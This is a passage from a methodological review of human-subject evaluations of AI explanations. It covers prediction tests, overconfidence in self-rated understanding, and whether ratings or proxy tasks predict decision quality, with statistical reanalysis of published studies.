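| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. The margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points, so other explanations may have helped without the experiment detecting it. Both successes are also tentative, because the table contains 20 comparisons and about one would be expected to look significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect.

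Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the same cases twice. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from practice. Piltaver and colleagues guarded against learning during the test by requiring respondents to answer a trial question correctly before each task and by varying the order of questions so that each appeared equally often at every position.

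An explanation can fail to cover the test case, as happened with one film review. The model classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule consisted of the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and could not help participants predict the model's output. Across all the kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right. The edited text was also unlike anything a real reviewer would write, a common problem when a program generates the test cases.

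Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments with the help of a model. In the main design, the model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The model with two facts was simple enough to work out by hand:

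predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then saw 12 new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored each guess by how many dollars it was from the model's prediction. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed most accurately. People who saw all the weights of the eight-fact model guessed least accurately, worse even than those who saw no weights, which suggests that more information about a model can make it harder to predict.

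Seeing the weights also made it harder to assess the model. One apartment had one bedroom but three bathrooms, and the formula gave it an unreasonably high price of $1,516,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. The same happened when 750 new participants saw prices typical of the whole United States. But the difference did not appear among 1,000 people who estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In a final experiment with 800 people, a warning about the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

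Later researchers have also used language models in place of human participants. *ALMANACS* (2023) measures how much an explanation helps a predictor anticipate a language model's answers to new yes-or-no questions. The test questions deliberately differ from the training questions, because a predictor could answer familiar ones by interpolating between known answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanations, so a correct prediction may not depend on them. It also cites 2025 work by Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended counterfactual simulation to longer generated answers and found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

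### Changing the outcome and finding the fault

A test of intervening can have many right answers. Suppose a manager has to edit a rejected application to earn it an interview. If she improves every fact, she will probably succeed without knowing which ones mattered. The "explain" task prevents this by making respondents say which facts are irrelevant. Limiting the number of changes would also prevent it.

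Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could improve a model. They took the worse of their two religion models and showed ten people the most influential words in ten documents. Each person marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the model without those words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting models, and five more on each of the next 50, which produced 250 models. The researchers measured accuracy on the web pages, which the participants never saw. Accuracy rose, although the participants had no expertise in machine learning and the three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per model.

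This is a practical ability, but people can have it without knowing much about the model. Someone who knows that an author's name has nothing to do with atheism can remove the name without understanding how the model weighs words. The experiment also had no group that chose words without LIME.

In a test of explaining, people state the rule behind a system's outputs or diagnose a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues planted a fault by training an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its answers, all correct except those for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart.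 They then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the same questions again.

Three judges read the answers independently. After the students saw the explanations, the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The explanations probably caused much of this change, but hearing the same question twice may also have prompted some students to look harder at the backgrounds. Every student saw the explanations in the second round, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers without them.

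Written answers also favor people who write well. A student who has noticed the snow may write only "the setting", and the judges must decide whether that counts. They should agree on rules beforehand and not know whether an answer came before or after the explanation. Multiple-choice questions require less verbal skill, but listing "snow" as an option would give the answer to people who would not have thought of it. Researchers could instead follow the written answer with cases, such as a wolf on grass, that reveal whether someone has found the fault.

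Researchers hardly ever test users' ability to design a system, because designing takes expertise and far more time than most studies allow. Scoring would also be hard, since two good designs may have little in common. In principle, engineers could rebuild a small neural network by setting its connections by hand, and researchers could compare the two networks' outputs.

### What an explanation leaves unsaid

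People can use the information in an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. The applicant's attribution subtracts 11 points for her employment gap, but it doesn't show that every applicant with a gap loses 11 points, or that gaps matter more than test results across the whole system. Anyone who concludes either has applied a local explanation to the whole model. Researchers can detect this mistake by including questions whose right answer is "cannot tell from this explanation".

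In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how well 200 people understood explanations of models that predict the risk of disease. Most of the participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four explanations and, for each one, judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about information the explanation gave ("explicated") and the other was about information it left out ("unspecified"). Each explanation concerned a different disease and patient, to stop people from carrying knowledge from one to the next. The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were correct.

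On questions about explicated information, people answered correctly 85% of the time with a map showing how two factors affected one patient's prediction, 68% with a chart of feature importance for the whole model, 53% with counterfactuals, and 50% with the model's own formula or tree. On questions about unspecified information, they were right 39% of the time with counterfactuals and significantly less often with the others, at roughly 20% to 27% judging by the published regression coefficients. Choosing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. People who wrongly gave a definite answer were also more confident than those who recognized that the information was missing.

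Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. The evidence for this as a general rule is weak. When asked about information the explanation didn't specify, people did about as badly with the formula or tree, which they found hard to understand, as with easier explanations. Only counterfactuals were noticeably more misleading. The test format may also account for some of the errors, since people expect test questions to have answers.

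*Explanation Navigator* looked at how people draw unsupported conclusions from explanations. In interviews, nine people with no training in machine learning studied three explanations of a credit decision. One was a set of curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if a single fact changed. All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to decide which facts had mattered most, and assumed that the curves would hold for other applicants. Seven thought that the facts listed in a counterfactual were the most important ones in the original decision. The curves and counterfactuals supported none of these conclusions. Seeing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably correct the mistakes, partly because people took apparent agreement between them as confirmation.

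In the experiment that followed, 316 people saw either these curves or a local feature attribution for two sample applicants. Some also used a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation, and others used a fuller version that then answered it with another explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanations contained the answers to four questions, and for the other six the right answer was "cannot tell". People recognized these unanswerable questions at very different rates:

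| What people used beforehand | Feature attribution | Curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Most of the improvement seems to be genuine. More than three quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation, which repeatedly reminded them of its limits, so some may simply have become readier to answer "cannot tell". But that habit would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, and for feature attributions those scores rose from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4% with the fuller chatbot.

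The mix of questions affects scores here, as it does in a prediction test. Someone who answered "cannot tell" to all ten questions would score 60%, while people who had seen only the curves averaged 40.1%. Researchers need to report scores on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as *Explanation Navigator* does, so that a high score from always answering "cannot tell" isn't mistaken for understanding.

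An inference that counts as correct in forward simulation can count as an error on a question about missing information. A manager who has seen one applicant lose points for an employment gap can sensibly predict that another applicant with a gap will lose points too. She will often be right, even though the explanation doesn't establish it. Researchers therefore have to make clear whether they want her best guess or only what the explanation supports. She needs to know the difference in her job, because a good guess may be enough to decide which rankings to check, but not to tell an applicant why he was rejected.

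## Experiments that compare users' ratings with their test results

A manager who mistakes her own guess for part of the explanation will probably also overrate her understanding of the system. Psychologists found that people overrate their understanding of zippers and can openers before anyone looked for the same mistake in users of AI. In the psychologists' experiments, people rate their understanding, do a task that requires it, and then rate it again.

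### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught people to rate their understanding of how things work on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated their understanding of 48 items and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, with a causal chain connecting the steps. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

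People rated their understanding of how things work higher before they wrote explanations than afterward. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) summarize four likely causes in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, whereas they can tell when they have recalled the name of a capital city. They also get little practice at explaining. A feature attribution seems especially likely to encourage the second mistake, because it lists the parts (employment gap, test results,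 experience) with a number beside each but doesn't show the manager how they combine for other applicants.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. A manager with an explanation on her screen could make the same mistake.

A lower second rating doesn't prove that the first was wrong. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, likewise suggest that people judge one kind of knowledge before they explain and another kind afterward. A manager could correctly rate her understanding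 of the ranking at 6 because she knows how to use it, and then correctly rate it at 3 because she has found out that she can't say how it calculates scores.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people also lower their ratings after explaining something unrelated. If failing to explain a zipper can make a manager doubt her grasp of the hiring system, part of the drop is a general loss of confidence. Researchers therefore can't use the size of the drop to measure how much people overestimated their understanding. They also need a test with right and wrong answers.

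### Ratings before and after a test of a loan model

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a model that predicted whether borrowers on a fictional lending platform would miss a payment. The model, a random forest of 100 decision trees, used seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with SHAP explanations, which shaded facts red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. They could also bring up other requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

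Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. Both groups explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight prediction questions, and then saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others, and 7 meant they thought they knew each fact's exact effect and how the facts interacted.

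| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

From the exploration stage to the end, the average rating fell by 0.87 points among people with a moderator and by 1.11 points among crowd workers. About 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their rating by at least one point. The first ratings look too high, since the moderated group answered an average of only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66, while guessing would have produced slightly fewer than two correct answers.

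Answering the questions did not lower the ratings in either group. People got most of the answers wrong but remained as confident as before until they saw their results. Writing an explanation lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes for the crowd workers. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to make the effort. Adding a text box to an online questionnaire may therefore not make ratings more realistic.

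Some people may have lowered their ratings too much at the end. Six of the eight questions asked which of five bands the predicted risk would fall into, such as 21–40%, and an answer in the neighboring band counted as wrong. On average, people's answers were only a little more than one band off, compared with 1.7 bands for guessing. Crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even after getting five of the eight questions right, which is far better than chance, possibly because they didn't know how hard the test was.

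The crowd workers' final average of 3.64 was also lower than the 4.33 they gave before they saw any explanation. This decline doesn't show that the explanations made them understand less, because they had overrated themselves from the beginning, when they had seen only 16 borrowers and 16 predictions. No group gave the same series of ratings without writing anything or taking a test, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from being asked repeatedly.

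### Useful and empty explanations with equal satisfaction

Everyone in the loan study saw the same kind of explanation, but the 2025 experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* compared good explanations with empty ones. Its 189 participants, in three groups of 63, chose at what age people in invented cases should start drawing Social Security, the American public pension. Someone who starts later gets higher monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends partly on how long the person lives.

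Participants practiced on ten cases and saw the best ages after each one. One group got no explanations. A second group got placebic explanations, for example that starting at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group got "actionable" explanations, for example that this person would live long and should therefore start late to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help. These were the average errors, in years:

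| Explanations during practice | Error in practice | Error in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had read actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had read placebic ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. The researchers had decided to treat the groups as equivalent if their satisfaction differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and the equivalence test was just significant (p = .048). Eiband and colleagues had found a similar result for trust, but they didn't test what participants had learned.

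The benefit of actionable explanations over no explanations is less certain. The difference in error, 0.35 years, was not quite significant (p = .07). The difference in bonus pay was significant (p = .04), but the bonus came from the same 18 choices of age. It fell by a quarter for each year of error, so it rewarded people who were often nearly right and treated all errors of four years or more the same. Seeing the best age after every practice case was also a form of teaching, and the group without explanations improved between practice and test too.

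Two other ratings did correlate with performance. Participants who agreed more strongly that the practice had prepared them for the test made smaller errors (r = −.39), as did those who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them understand the cases (r = −.32). Satisfaction with the agent, mostly a rating of enjoyment, was almost unrelated to error (r = −.07).

The rating of how much the explanations had helped may have picked up some of the difference in quality. The published test statistics imply that the actionable group's average rating was about 0.4 points higher than the placebic group's. Relative to how much individuals varied, that gap was about half the size of the gap in test errors. It wasn't statistically significant, but the groups weren't equivalent on this rating either. A larger study might have found that users notice an empty explanation when they rate whether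 it helped them, but not when they rate whether they enjoyed themselves.

However, the correlations with performance could have arisen because success in the test raised participants' ratings. As in the experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants knew how well they had done before they filled in the questionnaire. *Beyond Satisfaction* itself concludes that these ratings depended more on how well people had done than on which explanations they had read.

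The test also measured knowledge of pensions rather than of a model. The best ages came from a pension calculator that everyone treated as correct, so a financial adviser could have done well without reading any explanations. In the hiring example, the equivalent test would measure whether managers had learned to pick good employees. A manager could become very good at picking them and still be unable to predict the rankings of a system that marks down women. The experiment is good evidence that people's satisfaction may not reflect whether they learned anything, but weaker evidence about how well they judge their understanding of an AI system.

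### Wrong explanations that people feel they understand

In their experiment with curves and heatmaps, Baer and colleagues tested 200 participants on the system itself by asking them to predict how an AI would sort the curves into two classes. There was no real AI. The researchers generated random wiggly lines and added a peak for one class or a valley for the other, so they knew exactly what determined each answer. For the less correct explanations, they slid the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part, which left it looking just as convincing as before.

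Each participant saw explanations at one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Afterward, they described in their own words what they thought the AI based its answers on.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy in the test | People who stated the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
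| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right.

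Ratings changed much less than test results. The share of people who agreed that they understood how the AI works was 59% with fully correct heatmaps, 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness. Between the most and least correct heatmaps, the share who could predict at least 16 answers fell from 45% to zero. Ratings may have fallen because people noticed during practice that their predictions kept failing. But roughly 18 of the 48 people with the least correct heatmaps still said they understood the AI, though none of them could predict its answers well.

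Some of those 18 may have formed a coherent but wrong idea of the AI's rule. If a heatmap repeatedly covers a rising stretch of the curve next to the real peak, a person can reasonably conclude that the AI looks for rising stretches. Others may have meant only that they understood the heatmap. When asked for the AI's rule, 23 people across the four groups described the highlighting and didn't mention the shape of the curve.

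Two tests of ability produced different results for the same people. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted accurately, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine stated a wrong rule and two said they had found no pattern. Luck can't explain the 11 who predicted well without stating the rule correctly, because a person who guesses has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to recognize the shapes without being able to describe them. The two people who judged the written answers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

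Conversely, at 85% correctness, only eight of the 17 people who stated the right rule predicted at least 16 answers. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter doesn't help much when the heatmap partly highlights the wrong place. This complicates comparing these results with ratings, because someone who agrees that she understands how the AI works may be thinking of the rule, but Baer and colleagues compared the ratings only with prediction.

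### How much a weak correlation can show

Across all levels of correctness, the five ratings in this experiment correlated strongly with one another (between .65 and .83) and weakly with accuracy (.24 at most). The correlations with accuracy were between .28 and .43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and most were close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues infer that ratings correlate with tested understanding only when explanations are fully correct.

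At the two lowest levels of correctness, ratings may simply have correlated poorly with test scores because the scores varied mostly by luck, which no rating can predict well. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, scores still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 20), or .112. The actual standard deviations were .131 at 70% correctness and .125 at 55%, so most of the differences between people were probably luck.

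Baer and colleagues don't report how reliable their accuracy scores were, but the averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. A standard formula for tests with right and wrong answers is:

reliability = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − p(1 − p) / (k × s²))

Here k is the number of questions, p the average accuracy and s the standard deviation of accuracy. The formula assumes that the questions are equally hard and that each answer is independent of the others. For the fully correct heatmaps, p(1 − p) is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214 and k × s² is 20 × 0.237² = 1.123. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.190, so the reliability is (20 / 19) × (1 − 0.190) = .85.

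Random error in a test weakens its correlation with anything else. To find the correlation that researchers should expect to see, they multiply the true correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. The last column below applies this to a true correlation of .40 between felt understanding and the ability to predict:

| Correctness | Standard deviation of accuracy | Estimated reliability | Expected correlation if the true one is .40 |
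| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | .237 | .85 | .37 |
| 85% | .179 | .67 | .33 |
| 70% | .131 | .29 | .22 |
| 55% | .125 | .21 | .18 |

With about 50 people in a group, chance alone can easily produce a correlation anywhere between −.28 and .28 when the true value is zero. In the groups at 70% and 55% correctness, a real relationship of .40 would usually be indistinguishable from chance. The near-zero correlations in those groups are therefore very weak evidence about ratings, and mostly confirm that hardly anyone had learned to predict the AI.

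The group at 85% correctness is more informative because its members differed a good deal in how well they could predict, and the test measured those differences fairly well. If the true correlation were .40, the observed one would seldom be close to zero. Yet it was close to zero for most of the five statements, the exception being the one about helpfulness, at .25. This is some evidence that a slightly wrong explanation can remove the correlation between feeling that one understands and being able to predict.

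This isn't strong evidence. The ratings also contain random error, which would lower the expected .33 somewhat. With 51 people in each group, the difference between correlations of .35 and zero falls just short of statistical significance, so the contrast between 100% and 85% correctness needs to be replicated. If it is replicated, it matters a great deal in practice, because people who use real explanation methods rarely know whether an explanation is fully correct or slightly wrong.

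Baer and colleagues also divided the people with fully correct heatmaps into those who had predicted at least 16 answers correctly and those who hadn't. Ratings correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 in the higher-scoring group and at around zero in the lower-scoring group. They suggest that ratings are informative mainly for people who already predict well. But many people in the lower-scoring group were close to guessing, so the differences between their scores were again largely due to luck, and a near-zero correlation is to be expected.

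### Ratings and test scores for different designs

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, report a result more favorable to ratings. They had 199 people study an algorithm that sorted applicants to a graduate school into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some people could only look through fixed examples, while others could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the algorithm added up its score. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered.

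Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm and rated, from 1 to 7, whether they understood it. Some of the questions concerned facts whose names the researchers had hidden, so that nobody could answer by assuming that better grades must help. The group averages were:

| What people used | Right answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of facts only | 4.63 | 4.70 |
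| Fixed examples | 5.18 | 4.98 |
| Fixed examples and bar chart | 5.97 | 5.00 |
| Adjustable examples | 6.94 | 5.34 |
| Adjustable examples and bar chart | 7.50 | 5.39 |

The five designs ranked in the same order on both measures. A researcher with only the ratings would have chosen the same best design, but with a poor idea of how much better it was.

Cheng and colleagues emphasize a disagreement instead. In their analysis, adjustable examples raised both scores and ratings, while the bar chart raised only scores. They suggest that the chart revealed how complicated the algorithm was, which made people feel that they understood it less well than they did. That could be true, but the numbers don't require it. Averaged over both versions, adjustable examples added about 1.65 right answers and 0.38 rating points. The chart added about 0.68 right answers, so at the same rate it should have added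 about 0.15 rating points. It actually added 0.04, with a margin of error of roughly 0.35. The experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of 0.15 from none. (The published analysis puts the gains in right answers higher, at about two and one, apparently because its baseline mixes the control group with the people who saw fixed examples without a chart.)

Ratings look much less reliable in comparisons between individuals. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly but didn't rate their understanding higher. People who described themselves as more familiar with technology rated their understanding considerably higher but didn't answer more questions correctly. Someone familiar with technology could therefore rate their understanding higher than a graduate who answered more questions correctly. Because the researchers assigned people to designs at random,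 such differences tended to cancel out in the group averages.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, likewise found that ratings and test results rose together. In two studies with 90 participants each, participants judged which of three people a model would classify with the most confidence. Some saw no explanation, some saw examples of how changing a detail would change the model's confidence, and some saw a graph of such changes. Both kinds of explanation raised test scores and trust in both studies.

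In the study on predicting incomes, people trusted the graph more than the examples and were more satisfied with it, but did not score significantly higher on the test. The graph's advantage was nonetheless similar on all three measures. On the scale that Le and colleagues used, it was .28 for satisfaction, .26 for trust and .23 for test scores. The study therefore isn't clear evidence that ratings and test results diverge.

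*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest differences between kinds of explanation. It compares three ways of showing which parts of a picture influenced an image classifier. LIME cuts out and highlights whole sections of the picture, Grad-CAM colors areas from cold to warm according to their importance, and Guided Backpropagation mostly picks out the edges of important objects. The 166 participants, graduates in information or communication technology, each saw one kind of map. They estimated the classifier's accuracy on particular classes of image and predicted which images it would get right.

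People's satisfaction and their trust in the classifier and the map were about the same whichever map they saw, but Grad-CAM improved their abilities most. Kares and colleagues had expected Guided Backpropagation to do best with users, but it did best only on mathematical measures such as correctness. Some of these measures were related to how well people did, though often in the opposite direction from what one would expect, so researchers can't use them to decide whether to believe the ratings or the test.

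With roughly 55 people per map, a small difference in satisfaction could have gone unnoticed. Each participant also saw only one kind of map, and comparing maps directly can reveal differences that separate ratings do not. Kares and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to prefer Grad-CAM to LIME, including one case in which they ranked the two.

### When ratings carry information

The correlations in these experiments are too low to judge an individual's understanding from her own rating. Suppose that felt and tested understanding correlate at .40, near the top of the range that Baer and colleagues found, and that both follow a bell curve. A manager who rates her understanding above the median then has about a 63% chance of scoring above the median on the test. If a company let managers use the hiring system because they rated their understanding above the median, more than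 a third of those managers would score below the median on the test.

Group averages are more useful than individual ratings, because people who underrate their understanding offset those who overrate it. Averages worked well for Cheng and colleagues, whose designs all described the same algorithm accurately but differed in how easily people could explore it. Users can notice that kind of difference because they can try something, see what happens and feel that they have learned from it.

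Averaging ratings can't remove a mistake that everyone makes for the same reason. A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the curve, or an explanation that only repeats that 70 is the best age, may mislead a thousand readers as easily as ten. Ratings are therefore least dependable when explanations differ in whether they are true or add anything new, unless people see how their own predictions turn out.

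The meaning of a rating also depends on when users give it. A rating given after the test results, as in *Beyond Satisfaction*, will probably agree better with performance, but it adds little to the score the researcher already has. A rating given beforehand measures what users believe when they start to rely on their understanding, as they would at work, where nobody shows them a score.

As with trust, asking for a number makes that earlier rating easier to check. Before the test, the manager could say how many of 20 rankings she expects to predict correctly. If she says 17 and gets 11, she has overestimated herself by six. She should also know that guessing would get about ten right, so that she can interpret her score of 11.

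## Whether ratings or tests predict good decisions

A manager who predicts 18 of 20 rankings correctly may still choose worse candidates than one who predicts only 11. Researchers can check whether ratings or prediction tests predict good decisions by using the same explanations in those evaluations and in a decision task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using a simulated AI that judged how fatty a meal was.

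### The same explanations in two tasks

Both experiments used 24 photographs of food. For each plate, the AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Participants saw example-based explanations for half of the plates and rule-based ones for the other half. The examples were four other plates that the AI identified as similar. The rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had detected, which were sometimes wrong. For instance, it misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

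In the first experiment, a proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the food themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation, 19 had the advice alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
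| Predicting the AI: right predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the food: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging the food: people who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that results from proxy tasks may not predict results from real tasks, and that trust and preference may not predict how well people decide. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

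The conclusion about ratings holds for cases where the AI was wrong. People who judged the food trusted the ingredient lists more than the examples, but were worse at rejecting bad advice when they saw the lists. Overall accuracy was about the same, at roughly 74% with examples and 73% with lists. The difference in rejecting bad advice is based on few decisions, because each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. In one comparison, higher ratings went with better decisions. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful, and gave more right answers (74% against 68%).

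The case against proxy tasks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Prediction accuracy was the same for both kinds of explanation, so the prediction test didn't favor the wrong one, but it did miss a difference that appeared when people had to catch the AI's errors. People's preferences reversed, which is a reason to distrust ratings collected during a proxy task.

The prediction test may have missed the difference between the two explanations because participants could see each plate's true fat content. Anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, well above the actual average of 64%. On the plates where the AI was wrong, the true answer was the wrong prediction, and people scored only 40% and 41% with the two explanations. A test that hid the fat content might have shown a difference. The experiments also differed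 in more than the task, since people who judged the food saw the AI's answer but not the true one. One pair of experiments like this can show that a prediction test sometimes misses what matters for decisions, but not how often.

### Mental effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by mental effort. People asked to predict the AI had to study its explanations. They found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5) and therefore preferred the examples. People judging the food could skip the explanations, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many did so when they saw a list and took the AI's advice. The lists may also have made the AI seem more competent because they looked like harder work.

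This is plausible, but Buçinca and colleagues measured mental effort only in the prediction task, so they don't know whether people skipped the lists. A third study gives some support. In it, 11 people judged the food in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suggest that talking made participants think harder about the explanations.

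In the second experiment, where participants worked silently, 37% preferred examples. If that rate applied to the small study, the chance that eight or more of its 11 participants would prefer them is about 2%. But the 11 were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, the others were crowd workers online, and no group comparable to the 11 worked silently. The small study also complicates the main result, because many of its participants said examples made errors easier to spot, yet accepted wrong advice more often when they had examples.

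If researchers ask a manager to think aloud or to study every explanation from the hiring system, she may catch mistakes that she would miss on an ordinary afternoon with 200 applications.

### Decision quality as the criterion

Some researchers would measure decisions directly instead of relying on ratings or tests of understanding. Companies buy a hiring system to hire better people, so an explanation that doesn't help with that has little value, even if managers understood or enjoyed it. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly list the joint performance of people and AI among the criteria missing from an existing classification of evaluation methods.

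The reply is that decision quality mixes the user's skill, the system's accuracy and her reliance on it, so a good result doesn't show what she understood. The food experiment illustrates the problem. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and suppose that people would respond to right and wrong advice at the same rates as before:

accuracy with examples = 0.78(1 − e) + 0.63e

accuracy with ingredient lists = 0.81(1 − e) + 0.48e

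The two are equal when the AI's error rate, e, is 0.03 / 0.18, or one in six. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the lists score 79% and the examples 77%. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the lists score 68% and the examples 72%. The 3-point advantage of the lists could be due to chance, so the exact crossover point is unreliable. But a company that chose an explanation by decision quality alone might have to change its choice if a software update changed the AI's error rate, even if its managers understood just as much as before.

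Average accuracy can also stay the same while people's behavior changes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often without changing their overall accuracy, because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. When accuracy does rise, the explanation may not be the cause. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, but once they saw its explanation, only their confidence rose. Yet 16 of 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used accuracy as a measure of reliance.

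Random assignment deals with part of this objection. If the company gives explanations to a randomly chosen half of its managers, the two groups should have similar skill, and any difference in their decisions is an effect of the explanations. The company may not care how the effect came about, but it will when the system changes, when a decision goes wrong and someone has to find out why, or when the person who needs the explanation is an applicant, who makes no decisions with the system.

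### Studies of understanding and decisions together

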